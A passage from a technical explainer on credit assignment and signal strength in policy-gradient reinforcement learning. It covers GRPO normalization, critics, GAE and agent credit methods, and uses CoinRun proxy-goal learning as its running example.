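where k is the number of successes and each gradient is that of an attempt's log-probability. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. For one success in eight it is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Without the division in GRPO's formula, the factor would be squared, giving 0.11, so dividing triples the effect of a lone success.

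In the coin decision with p = 0.01, the division gives an average push of about 0.026 across all groups, including those that contribute no push. The label's push is about 38 times as strong, compared with 100 times without the division.

In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO raised the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter of tasks to 99%, compared with 88% for a variant without the division. But each of the 6,000 tasks had its own parameter, so the tasks could not interfere with one another as they can in a shared network.

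A silent group may still change the model for reasons other than reward. Many implementations add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested 190 mathematics problems on which a small model had either always succeeded or always failed in 512 attempts. The penalty dominated the updates on these problems, which mainly kept the model close to its reference. If a model starts with the proxy goal, silent groups could therefore help preserve that goal.

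*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several methods meant to avoid wasting these groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples replacements, which requires extra attempts. GRESO predicts which tasks will be silent and skips them, which saves computation. Both methods can make disambiguating tasks even rarer. Suppose such tasks make up 2% of the training set and 7.7% of their groups contain a contrast, while half of the groups for other tasks do. Disambiguating tasks then supply only about 0.3% of the groups that remain after filtering. A filter based only on the spread of rewards can't distinguish a task the model has mastered from one on which it consistently pursues the wrong goal. It would also have to check whether the rewards were high or low.

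Another approach is to compare each attempt with a fixed standard instead of the group's average, so that eight failures still produce an update. In the two-action example this update is small, as it was with the optimistic critic, because penalizing an action that has a probability of 99% barely changes the policy.

### When normalization enlarges a small gap

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the conclusion that small gaps teach little. Suppose one of eight attempts goes straight to the coin and earns 1.0, while the other seven take a detour and earn 0.9. The mean is 0.9125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the direct attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the detours had earned 0 or 0.999, because the gap appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The advantages shrink only when the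 gap is so tiny that the small constant implementations add to the denominator becomes significant.

The cancellation requires that nothing else in the group affects the reward. Suppose four of the eight attempts die and earn nothing, for reasons unrelated to the route. If the direct attempt survives, the standard deviation is 0.46. The direct attempt gets an advantage of 1.16 and the surviving detours get 0.94, a difference of 0.22, compared with 3.02 when no attempts died. The method now reinforces both routes almost equally. If the direct attempt is one of the four that die, it gets an advantage of −1 and the surviving detours get +1, so the update favours the proxy. The benefit of the direct route appears only over many groups.

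Additional rewards can have the same effect. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines a reward for accuracy with one for diverse answers. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the two weighted variances plus a covariance term. If all the answers in a group are equally accurate, the diversity reward alone determines the advantages, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to full size. The group then produces an update, but the update contains no information about which answers were right.

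Normalization also enlarges the differences between returns in ordinary episodes. If eight attempts at a normal level all reach the coin, but a few steps apart, discounting makes their returns slightly unequal, and normalization turns these small differences into full-sized advantages for speed. Enlarging the gap in a disambiguating level therefore doesn't guarantee that its updates outweigh those from other levels. This enlargement also doesn't apply to the coin and cheese experiments, which used a critic and didn't compare groups of attempts at the same level.

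## How one reward is divided among the actions of an episode

Suppose the agent takes the coin in some attempts and runs past it in others, so the returns differ. Credit assignment is then the problem of finding the *deciding action*, the one step out of perhaps 200 that caused the returns to differ.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, doesn't try. For each step t it computes g_t, the gradient of the log-probability of the action the agent took, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable. After an episode of T steps with return R, it changes the weights in proportion to

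(R − b) × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T),

where b is a baseline such as the average return. R − b is the advantage, and every action gets the same one, as in GRPO.

Most actions in an episode probably make little difference to its reward. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) had language models continue partial solutions to mathematics problems many times from each intermediate step, and compared the success rates before and after the step. Most steps barely changed the chance of a correct answer.

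### Wrong credit cancels only on average

REINFORCE is nonetheless *unbiased*. Averaged over all the episodes the policy could produce, its update points in the direction that raises the expected return, and the credit given to irrelevant actions averages to zero.

Suppose the agent chooses between two equally likely actions at each of 200 steps. One choice, whether to take the coin, determines whether the return is 1 or 0. Each step has its own parameter, and increasing it makes the first action more likely and the second less likely, so g_t is 0.5 if the agent took the first action and −0.5 if it took the second. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure.

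An agent that takes the coin always succeeds, so the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An agent that runs past it always fails, so the update is (−0.5) × (−0.5), which is also 0.25. Every episode therefore pushes the policy toward the coin by the same amount. A jump on flat ground is followed by success as often as by failure, so its parameter moves by 0.25 in a random direction each time.

After n such episodes, the deciding action's parameter has moved by 0.25n and a typical irrelevant one by about 0.25√n. With n = 100, the deciding parameter has moved by 25 and a typical irrelevant one by about 2.5, so the deciding action stands out clearly. After a single episode, all 200 parameters have moved equally far. After four, about 25 of the 199 irrelevant ones will by chance have moved just as far as the deciding one. The deciding parameter is likely to have moved farther than all the others only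 after about ten episodes. Wrong credit therefore cancels only over repeated episodes, and disambiguating episodes are rare by definition.

The baseline also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because g_t averages to zero in every situation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

### How the noise grows with the length of the episode

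In this example, random changes to the other 199 parameters don't affect the parameter for the deciding action. The only noise in that parameter's updates comes from the return, which can vary for reasons unrelated to the coin, such as an enemy killing the agent. But an agent with separate parameters for every situation would have to learn about the coin again in each new level. A neural network can apply what it learned in one level to another because it shares weights across situations, but this sharing also lets noise from the other actions' updates affect the deciding action.

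At the opposite extreme, all T actions push on one shared parameter. Let v be the average squared size of g_t, which is 0.25 for two equally likely actions, and let Δ be the reward gap. The deciding action contributes an average push of vΔ. The gradients of different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is Tv. If the return is also nearly independent of each single action, the variance of the whole update is about

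Var(R) × T × v.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use this approximation to show that the noise in policy gradients grows nearly linearly with the number of steps. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so the average push equals its standard error when

n ≈ T × Var(R) / (v × Δ²).

An episode of 1,000 steps then needs 100 times as many repetitions as one of 10 steps, and a gap one-tenth the size also needs 100 times as many. The table gives n for three versions of the coin decision. In all three, every other action is a choice between two equally likely options. The push needs four times as many episodes to reach twice its standard error.

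| Coin decision | Separate parameters | Shared, T = 10 | Shared, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1, coin taken half the time | 1 | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Gap of 0.1, return variance of 0.25 from unrelated causes | about 100 | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Gap of 1, coin taken 1% of the time | about 100 | about 320 | about 25,000 |

These counts exclude ordinary episodes, which update the same weights and may add noise without pushing the agent toward the coin. If 2% of episodes are disambiguating and the other 98% are equally noisy, the number of disambiguating episodes needed rises by another factor of 50. This increase mostly disappears once the agent reliably completes ordinary levels, because R − b is then close to zero in them.

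A real network lies somewhere between separate parameters and a single shared one, and Zhang warns that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general, since the variance also depends on the baseline, the gradients of the actions and which episodes the policy produces. Confident steps, for example, add little variance. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a step at which one action has a probability of 99% adds about a twenty-fifth as much as an even choice between two actions. An episode of 1,000 steps with 10 even choices and the rest at 99% is thus about as noisy as one with 50 even choices alone.

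Longer episodes can also hurt learning in a way that the factor T leaves out. If success earns a reward of 1 and requires the right action at step 3 as well as many later actions, and the later ones succeed only 10% of the time, then getting step 3 right raises the expected return by only 0.1. The increase would be 1 if the later actions always succeeded.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, describe the accumulating noise as a random walk and link it to a common failure in language-model training, in which the gradient suddenly grows and performance collapses. As a remedy, they propose a baseline that accounts for how much gradient each attempt has accumulated so far. With 4 attempts per task, this method matched the performance of groups of 32, which is some evidence that much of the benefit of extra attempts comes from reducing noise.

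An ordinary group baseline also works poorly in long tasks because it estimates the agent's expected reward at the start and applies that estimate to every later step. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching repeatedly. The model's expected reward is much higher after a successful search than at the start, and much lower after a failed one. The gap between the fixed baseline and the expected reward grew with the number of turns, and the paper shows that in extreme cases a fixed baseline can make the gradient noisier than using no baseline.

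### Temporal-difference errors

A critic supplies a baseline for every situation, and it also allows a method to assign different advantages to different actions. After each step, the learner compares the critic's prediction before the action, V(s_t), with the reward received plus the discounted prediction afterwards. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

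If an action improves the agent's prospects and the critic recognizes it, the error is positive at once, however late the reward itself arrives.

*Generalized advantage estimation*, which Schulman and colleagues analyzed and popularized, gives each action the error at its own step plus a shrinking share of all later ones:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. When it is 0, an action is credited only with the error at its own step. When it is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the discounted return from that step on, minus V(s_t). This estimate is unbiased for the discounted objective however bad the critic is, but it includes the noise from everything that happens later. Values in between give little weight to errors that arise much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps later, which reduces the noise and introduces bias only if the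 critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99 in their experiments with simulated walking robots.

### A coin passed 80 steps too early

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method with a critic, and set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95. With these settings, the weight on errors more than about 20 steps ahead shrinks quickly. An invented episode with the same settings shows how much of the disambiguating signal reaches earlier actions.

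Suppose an ordinary level takes 180 steps and pays 10 at the right-hand end, and the critic has learned to predict this from the agent's position alone. At 80 steps from the end it predicts 10 × 0.999^80, or 9.23. In a disambiguating level the coin lies at exactly that spot, and the agent runs past it. The critic's prediction keeps climbing to 10. Only at the end wall, when no reward comes, does it fall to zero, giving a temporal-difference error of −10. (In the real game the fall might take several steps.)

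The share of that error which reaches the deciding action is

(0.999 × 0.95)^80 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. Its advantage is −0.15. The action 20 steps before the wall gets −3.5 and the last one gets the full −10, although by then nothing the agent did on its way to the wall could have made a difference. The final 20 actions together receive about 65% of the blame.

In another attempt at the same level, the agent touches the coin. It receives 10 where the critic predicted 9.23, so the deciding action gets an advantage of 0.77 only because it came early. The rewards that follow the two choices differ by 10, but their advantages differ by only 0.92, so the average push toward the coin is about 11 times weaker than it should be.

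This weakness is worse than the noise in REINFORCE because more episodes don't remove it. The large penalties near the wall cancel over many episodes, since whichever action the agent takes there gets the same −10. The missing credit at the coin is a bias that stays until the critic changes. Raising λ to 0.99 would increase the difference in advantages to 4.9, and λ = 1 would restore the full difference but also bring back the noise that λ was meant to suppress.

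In some episodes, the deciding action would not receive even the 1.5%. Langosco and colleagues collected experience in blocks of 256 steps. The usual implementation uses the critic's prediction in place of whatever happens after a block ends, so if the boundary falls between the coin and the wall, none of the negative prediction error at the wall is credited to the deciding action. With a delay of 80 steps and randomly placed boundaries, this would happen in about 31% of cases.

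A critic that had learned that the reward depends on the coin would avoid all this. If the agent takes the coin half the time, the critic predicts 5 just before the coin. If the agent then touches the coin, the error is +5. If it runs past, the prediction immediately drops to zero and the error is −5. The whole gap of 10 appears at the deciding action whatever the value of λ, and the 80 steps to the wall get no blame. Schulman and colleagues make the more general point that the true value function turns a delayed effect into an immediate one.

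### Can the critic learn what the coin means?

The critic in the invented episode resembles one that Langosco and colleagues examined, from an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Its predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. (The agent's policy had learned a somewhat different proxy.) A critic like this is accurate on ordinary levels, so training on them does little to change it.

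Disambiguating episodes do give the critic a reason to learn about the coin, and the comparison with minority-group examples works better for the critic than for the policy. The critic learns by supervised regression, predicting the return from each situation and receiving the return that followed as the label. An agent that runs past the coin and earns nothing supplies 80 situations, each labelled zero, in which the critic predicted more than 9. The critic can learn from these even if the agent never takes the coin. But all 80 come from one run through one level and share one outcome, so the critic probably learns much less from them than it would from 80 independent examples. Position alone predicts the reward in 98% of levels, so the critic could also memorize the 80 situations instead of learning about coins, as image classifiers do with waterbirds on land.

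The critic's training targets may also be weaker than this. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, point out that when these targets use λ below 1, they are built partly from the critic's own predictions, and the final reward counts for less at earlier steps, just as it does in the advantages. In our episode, the target just after the coin would be about 9.1, which is only slightly below the prediction of 9.2 and far from zero. The correction would spread back from the wall gradually, over repeated episodes.

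With λ = 0.95, almost none of the final reward reaches the first token of a language model's 1,000-token answer. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the critic's targets, kept a lower value for the policy, and pretrained the critic on answers from a fixed model. Together, these changes raised PPO's score on a competition mathematics test from 5.6 to 49.0. An equivalent change in CoinRun would make the critic's target zero at every step after the coin.

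A critic that predicts returns well overall can still be poor at telling actions apart. The critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which is good by the usual standard. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and identified the best one by running 256 continuations of each. For most of training, the critic gave its highest value to the best step little more often than chance. A critic can score well overall by estimating how easy each problem is, much as a CoinRun critic can by estimating how far the agent is through the level.

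In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a critic detects changes in a model's chance of success. In one example, the model correctly derived sin² x = 0 and then wrote that the only solution was x = 0. Sampled continuations showed the chance of success falling by 0.992 at that point, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Over many such intervals, the critic got the direction of change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. Many of the true changes are tiny and hard to measure, which pulls any critic's accuracy toward 50%. But in a separate comparison, leaving out the least certain intervals raised accuracy only to about 51% for a standard critic and to 54% for a new design built to track changes.

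Critics seem to become less reliable further from the reward. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) compares critics with sampled outcomes in long tasks for language agents and reports that the critics rank alternative actions less accurately as more steps remain, approaching random guessing far from the end. *SPPO* (2026) describes a "tail effect" in mathematical reasoning, where the critic separates good attempts from bad ones only near the end and fails to penalize the intermediate steps of failed attempts. The invented critic likewise registers the missing coin only at the wall. Critics can be inaccurate outside language models too. In 2018, *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, reported that learned critics failed to fit the true value function.

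Critics can still be useful despite these results. Jiang and colleagues found PPO more stable than GRPO as the number of turns grew, though slower, because the critic needs time to become informative. But a critic would help most when a rare decision comes long before the reward, and it has had the least opportunity to learn from such cases.

Even an accurate critic is of limited help, because it predicts what the current policy will earn. If the agent runs past the coin every time, the correct prediction for a disambiguating level is zero from the first step. Once the critic has learned this, its prediction does not drop at the wall or anywhere else, and every advantage is close to zero. *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima* (2026) describes the same effect in robot training, where the critic fits the common return once all attempts end in the same partial solution,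 and the advantages collapse to noise.

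## Measured effects of delay and unrelated rewards on learning

When an early action determines a much later reward, a longer delay and more unrelated reward should both increase the number of episodes an agent needs to learn. Researchers first studied this in small tasks where they knew which single decision mattered, and have since turned to language-model agents, where nobody knows in advance which actions matter.

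### Umbrellas, keys and delayed payments

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of small tasks that each test one ability. In the umbrella task, the agent observes at the start whether it will need an umbrella, and it can pick one up only at the first step. Every step except the last gives a random reward of +1 or −1. The last step gives +1 if the first choice was right and −1 if it was wrong. One set of runs lengthens the episode to as many as 100 steps. Another keeps the length fixed and adds irrelevant random features to the agent's observations.

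For an agent without a critic, we can calculate how much the random rewards slow learning. In a journey of N steps, they add N − 1 to the variance of the return, while the right choice adds only 2 to the return. If the agent starts by choosing at random and each decision has its own parameter, the average update toward the right choice equals its standard error after about N − 1 episodes, which is 9 for a journey of 10 steps and 99 for one of 100. If all the actions share one parameter, this takes about N² episodes, or 100 and 10,000 for the same journeys. A good critic would prevent most of this slowdown, because the agent can see whether it has the umbrella and the critic's estimate could change immediately after the right choice. The irrelevant features make it harder for the critic to learn which observations matter.

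Learning can also fail abruptly once the delay passes a certain length. In another of Osband and colleagues' tasks, the agent sees a signal at the first step and has to repeat it at the last. An actor-critic agent with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, did well with delays of up to 30 steps but no better than chance with longer ones, even after 10,000 episodes. Its training method passed errors back through only 30 steps. This task tests memory, because the rewarded action comes last, but a CoinRun agent that learns from blocks of 256 steps has a similar limit.

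Length has a different effect when success requires a series of correct choices. In the suite's "deep sea" task, the agent descends a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each step. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving right every time earns a reward of 1 at the end. An agent that moves at random succeeds once in 2^N episodes on average, which is 1,024 for 10 rows and about a million for 20. Meanwhile, the small penalties teach the agent to go left. Of the three methods that Osband and colleagues compared, only one, which was designed for exploration, performed well on large grids.

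The *key-to-door* task, from Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues' *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2019), adds unrelated rewards that the agent should collect. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, for no reward. It then collects apples in a second room, each of which gives a reward, and finally reaches a door that opens only with the key and gives a last reward. A fixed total reward from apples would not interfere with learning, because the baseline subtracts it, but a varying total adds noise. If the door's reward is 1 and the total from apples has a standard deviation of 5, an agent that takes the key half the time needs about 100 episodes before the push toward the key equals its standard error, compared with one episode without the apples. This is true even if every decision has its own parameter.

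Hung and colleagues gave their agent a memory and used it to assign credit. When the agent recalls an earlier moment, the method adds the agent's current value estimate to the reward at that earlier moment, which skips the apples in between. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues reduce the noise instead in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their baseline can use events that happen after an action, provided that these carry no information about which action the agent took. It can therefore subtract the reward from apples in that episode and leave the part of the return that depends on the key.

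*RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), trains a network to predict the return from the episode so far, and gives the agent each change in the prediction as an immediate reward. If the prediction jumps when the agent picks up a key, the agent gets the reward at that step. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, they reported that this was exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning. But the network first has to learn from complete episodes that the key matters. In CoinRun, it would have to learn that the coin matters from the rare levels where the coin has been moved, and a critic has the same difficulty.

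### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Experiments with language-model agents often use two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household, where the agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task such as heating an egg and putting it on the countertop. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, usually within 15 steps. In both, the main reward comes at the end. The usual baseline is GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so the experiments measure how much an agent gains from more precise credit assignment.

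*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO. Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, so GiGPO collects all visits to that state across eight attempts. For each visit, it records the action and the discounted return from that point on, then subtracts the average return over all the visits to get a step advantage. It adds this to the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt.

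In their WebShop example, the agent opens the wrong product from a page of search results in one attempt, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it moves on to the next page of results and fails. If the agent buys the product one step after opening it and the discount factor is 0.95, the right click has a return of 0.95, the wrong click has a return of 0.95³ = 0.86, and the move to the next page has a return of 0. Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives step advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These rank the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent later succeeded in that attempt.

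Suppose eight attempts at a CoinRun level reach exactly the same state just before the coin, and one of them takes it. GiGPO compares the eight actions there and favours the jump to the coin. Beyond the coin, no attempt earns any reward, so the step advantages are all zero and add no penalty for running to the wall. Before the coin, credit still depends partly on luck, since a needless jump is favoured if that attempt went on to take the coin.

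GiGPO groups visits to the same state, so it depends on states that recur exactly. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit, partly because untrained agents go in circles. Exact repeats would be much rarer in a video game with moving enemies, and without any repeats GiGPO becomes GRPO.

### Scoring actions in hindsight

A different approach asks how much more likely an action is once we know that the attempt succeeded. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use Bayes' rule to simplify this. If each action leads to a definite next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then

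P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | next state) / P(success | state).

If the agent takes the coin half the time, touching it raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, a ratio of 2. Running past the coin gives a ratio of 0, and a jump that doesn't change the chance of success gives a ratio of 1.

GraphHCA estimates these probabilities from a group of eight attempts. It merges identical states into a graph and works backwards from the ends, giving each state 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. The credit for an action is the logarithm of the next state's value minus that of the current state's value, normalized across all actions taken from the same state. This removes some of the luck from the credit GiGPO assigns. If jumping and walking on flat ground lead back to the same state equally fast, both get the same credit, whatever happened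 later in those attempts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average with the best continuation observed, success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model to evaluate its own actions. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's input and measures the resulting probability of each action. It divides this probability by the average for the attempt, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It then normalizes the product and adds it, with a weight, to the GRPO advantage. On ALFWorld with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, increasing the weight of this term from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 raised the success rate from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%.

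HCAPO works less well for early preparatory actions, which a delayed reward often depends on. The model readily identified cleaning an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to going to the right place or opening a container. Tan and colleagues therefore averaged each action's score with that of the next action. This raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for the smaller one.

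### Tracing what the checker verified

In many tasks, a program checks several facts to decide whether the agent succeeded. Ordinary training keeps only the final score. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the individual checks, and assigns credit to the actions that affected them.

For the egg task, the program checks that the agent has the right object and that the object is hot and in the right place. VICT first splits the program into these checks and tests whether together they reproduce the original score. During an attempt, it records which action changed each fact. If the attempt did better than the rest of its group, VICT looks for a small set of facts whose absence would have lowered the score. If it did worse, VICT looks for facts that would have raised the score if they had been different. It then adjusts the advantages of the actions linked to those facts. Taking,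 heating and placing the egg can all get extra credit, while opening the fridge gets none. An agent that takes the egg but puts it in the wrong place can get credit for the first action and blame for the second.

Li and colleagues tested whether the links mattered by shuffling them while crediting the same number of actions. With the 7-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld fell from 93.7% to 79.4%, close to the 77.6% they list for GRPO. Crediting only final actions such as a purchase gave 86.1%, and rewarding each satisfied fact gave 88.6%. Much of the gain therefore depends on crediting the right actions. However, VICT also uses information that the other methods don't have, supplied through adapters that took between 6.5 and 11.5 hours of work for each benchmark.

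### The size of the gains

The table gives success rates in percent for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The GiGPO row from Feng and colleagues is for the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Reported by | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Feng and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
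| GiGPO | Feng and colleagues | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | Tan and colleagues | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| VICT | Li and colleagues | 91.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 | 83.6 |
| GRPO | Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO | Zhu and colleagues | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | Zhu and colleagues | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

Every method did better than GRPO, often by 10 points or more, but GRPO's own score varies almost as much between papers. For the larger model on WebShop, Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO, about what Feng and colleagues report for GiGPO. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on WebShop, GraphHCA is only 0.4 points ahead of GiGPO. Tan and colleagues took their baseline figures from Feng and colleagues. Li and colleagues list the same GRPO figures, down to the standard deviations, although they report training for 300 updates and Tan and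 colleagues trained for 150. Some of VICT's lead may therefore come from longer training.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more closely matched comparison, using the smaller model on ALFWorld. Its method, GACA, mixes credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO's step credit, and gives step credit more weight when the model's response was unusually surprising for that attempt. Success was 85.9% with whole-attempt credit alone, 84.6% with step credit alone, 93.1% with the best fixed mixture and 96.9% with GACA. Randomly reassigning GACA's weights within each attempt reduced success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got more step credit. The 96.9% comes from one trained model at its best checkpoint.

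The 85.9% is surprisingly high for uniform credit. It is about 13 points above Feng and colleagues' figure for GRPO, a difference as large as GiGPO's whole gain in the original experiment. It comes from the best checkpoint in up to 300 training updates, which could explain part of the difference. This would fit the argument that errors in credit cancel out over many episodes, so uniform credit learns slowly but eventually catches up. In the comparison closest to a count of episodes, Zhu and colleagues found that GraphHCA reached GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the training steps, or roughly 50 updates instead of 150.

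### Do longer tasks gain more?

If uniform credit gets noisier as tasks get longer, precise credit should help most in long tasks. The evidence comes mainly from comparing types of ALFWorld task, which also differ in ways other than length. According to Zhu and colleagues, the longest types are examining an object under a lamp and putting away two objects. With the smaller model, GraphHCA raised success from 43.3% to 89.9% on the lamp tasks and from 51.6% to 95.8% on the two-object tasks. On the simplest tasks, which involve moving a single object, success rose from 88.2% to 100%.

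However, the simple tasks had little room to improve. GraphHCA eliminated all of GRPO's failures on the single-object tasks, 91% on the two-object tasks, 82% on the lamp tasks, and 56% on tasks that involve cooling something. By this measure, the gain doesn't clearly increase with task length. GRPO's result on the lamp tasks also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Feng and colleagues found that removing step credit hurt performance especially on the cooling and two-object tasks, but also on WebShop, where episodes are much shorter. A better test would vary the delay within a single task, as the umbrella experiment does.

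### When every attempt fails

More precise credit doesn't help an agent that never succeeds. In *TRCA* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues sampled attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training, and 96.5% of them failed. In 85.6% of the groups, every attempt failed. If the only reward is for success, GiGPO, HCAPO and GraphHCA all assign zero credit to every step in such a group, because the attempts all have the same outcome. VICT makes no correction either, since it adjusts an attempt only when that attempt's ordinary advantage is not zero.

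Zhang and colleagues reward progress directly. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task. The agent gets credit for finding relevant information or completing an intermediate step, and a penalty for invalid actions, so it can learn even when every attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal of this kind.

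Rewarding an intermediate step can create a new proxy goal. In the Keys and Chests game, a checklist might include "collect a key", which makes sense when keys are scarce. But an agent rewarded for each key could keep collecting keys it doesn't need. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is rewarded more often than the true goal, and checklists are meant to provide frequent rewards. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by giving part of the reward only the first time an attempt satisfies a checklist item.

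### Better credit for either goal

ALFWorld and WebShop measure how well an agent learns a task within a fixed amount of training. They don't test which of two competing goals the agent has learned. An agent with better credit assignment should learn faster from whatever earns reward, which in ordinary CoinRun levels includes going right.

Even perfect credit assignment does not determine which goal the agent learns in those levels, because the same final step touches the coin and reaches the end. A method like VICT could correctly identify that step as the one that satisfied the check "coin touched". The update would then make the agent more likely to move right when it sees a coin beside a wall, but the network could link the reward to either the coin or the wall.

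Better credit assignment helps more directly when the coin is in the middle of the level. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, all actions share one parameter, and the agent takes the coin 1% of the time, crediting only the deciding action would reduce the number of disambiguating episodes needed from about 25,000 to about 100. The number could not fall much further, because the agent takes the coin so rarely.

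Even when the right action gets credit, the agent might learn the wrong thing from it. After a credited jump to the coin, the network could learn to jump toward coins, or only to jump at that spot in that level. HCAPO has a further weakness because the same model chooses the actions and scores them. If the model treats reaching the right-hand end as the purpose of the game, it may give the highest scores to moves toward that end, even in an attempt that succeeded because the agent took the coin.

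## How much an episode's reward can tell a learner

An agent that rarely takes the coin needs many disambiguating episodes, even if every reward is credited to the right action. The reason may be that the reward contains too little information, or that the training method fails to use most of it. A better method could help only in the second case.

### One bit per episode

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this unit to compare two ways of training language models. In supervised learning, the model gets a correct next token at every position, so a longer text supplies more information. In policy-gradient training, new information comes through the advantage, which depends on a single reward, so an episode supplies roughly the same amount however long it is. When episodes are thousands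 of tokens long, the model therefore absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised learning.

Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this argument by training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that makes about 320,000 bits. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The smallest adapter had about 3 million parameters and did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, small adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. These results fit the argument, but the smallest adapter may also have done well because the task required only a small change to an already capable model.

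The gap between how much a model can learn per token from text and from reward widens with longer tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a token of ordinary text supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. A success-or-failure reward supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and less than a millionth of a bit per token after a million. These are upper limits, and the essay cautions that a model may learn less from either source.

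Even one bit per episode is optimistic for a rare behaviour. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in learning whether it succeeded is the *entropy*

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
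| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

At a success rate of 1%, a success is very informative, but the other 99% of attempts supply almost no information. If 2% of training episodes are disambiguating and the agent takes the coin in 1% of those, their rewards supply an average of 0.0016 bits per training episode, or one bit about every 620 episodes.

The thousandfold gap comes from comparing one reward with thousands of labelled tokens, so it doesn't apply to minority-group examples such as those in Waterbirds, where each picture has one label with two possible values. That label also supplies at most one bit on average when the network's probabilities are accurate. If the network gives the right label a probability of 1%, the label supplies 6.6 bits, as much as a success does for an agent that succeeds 1% of the time. However, every picture comes with a label, while the agent has to wait for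 a success.

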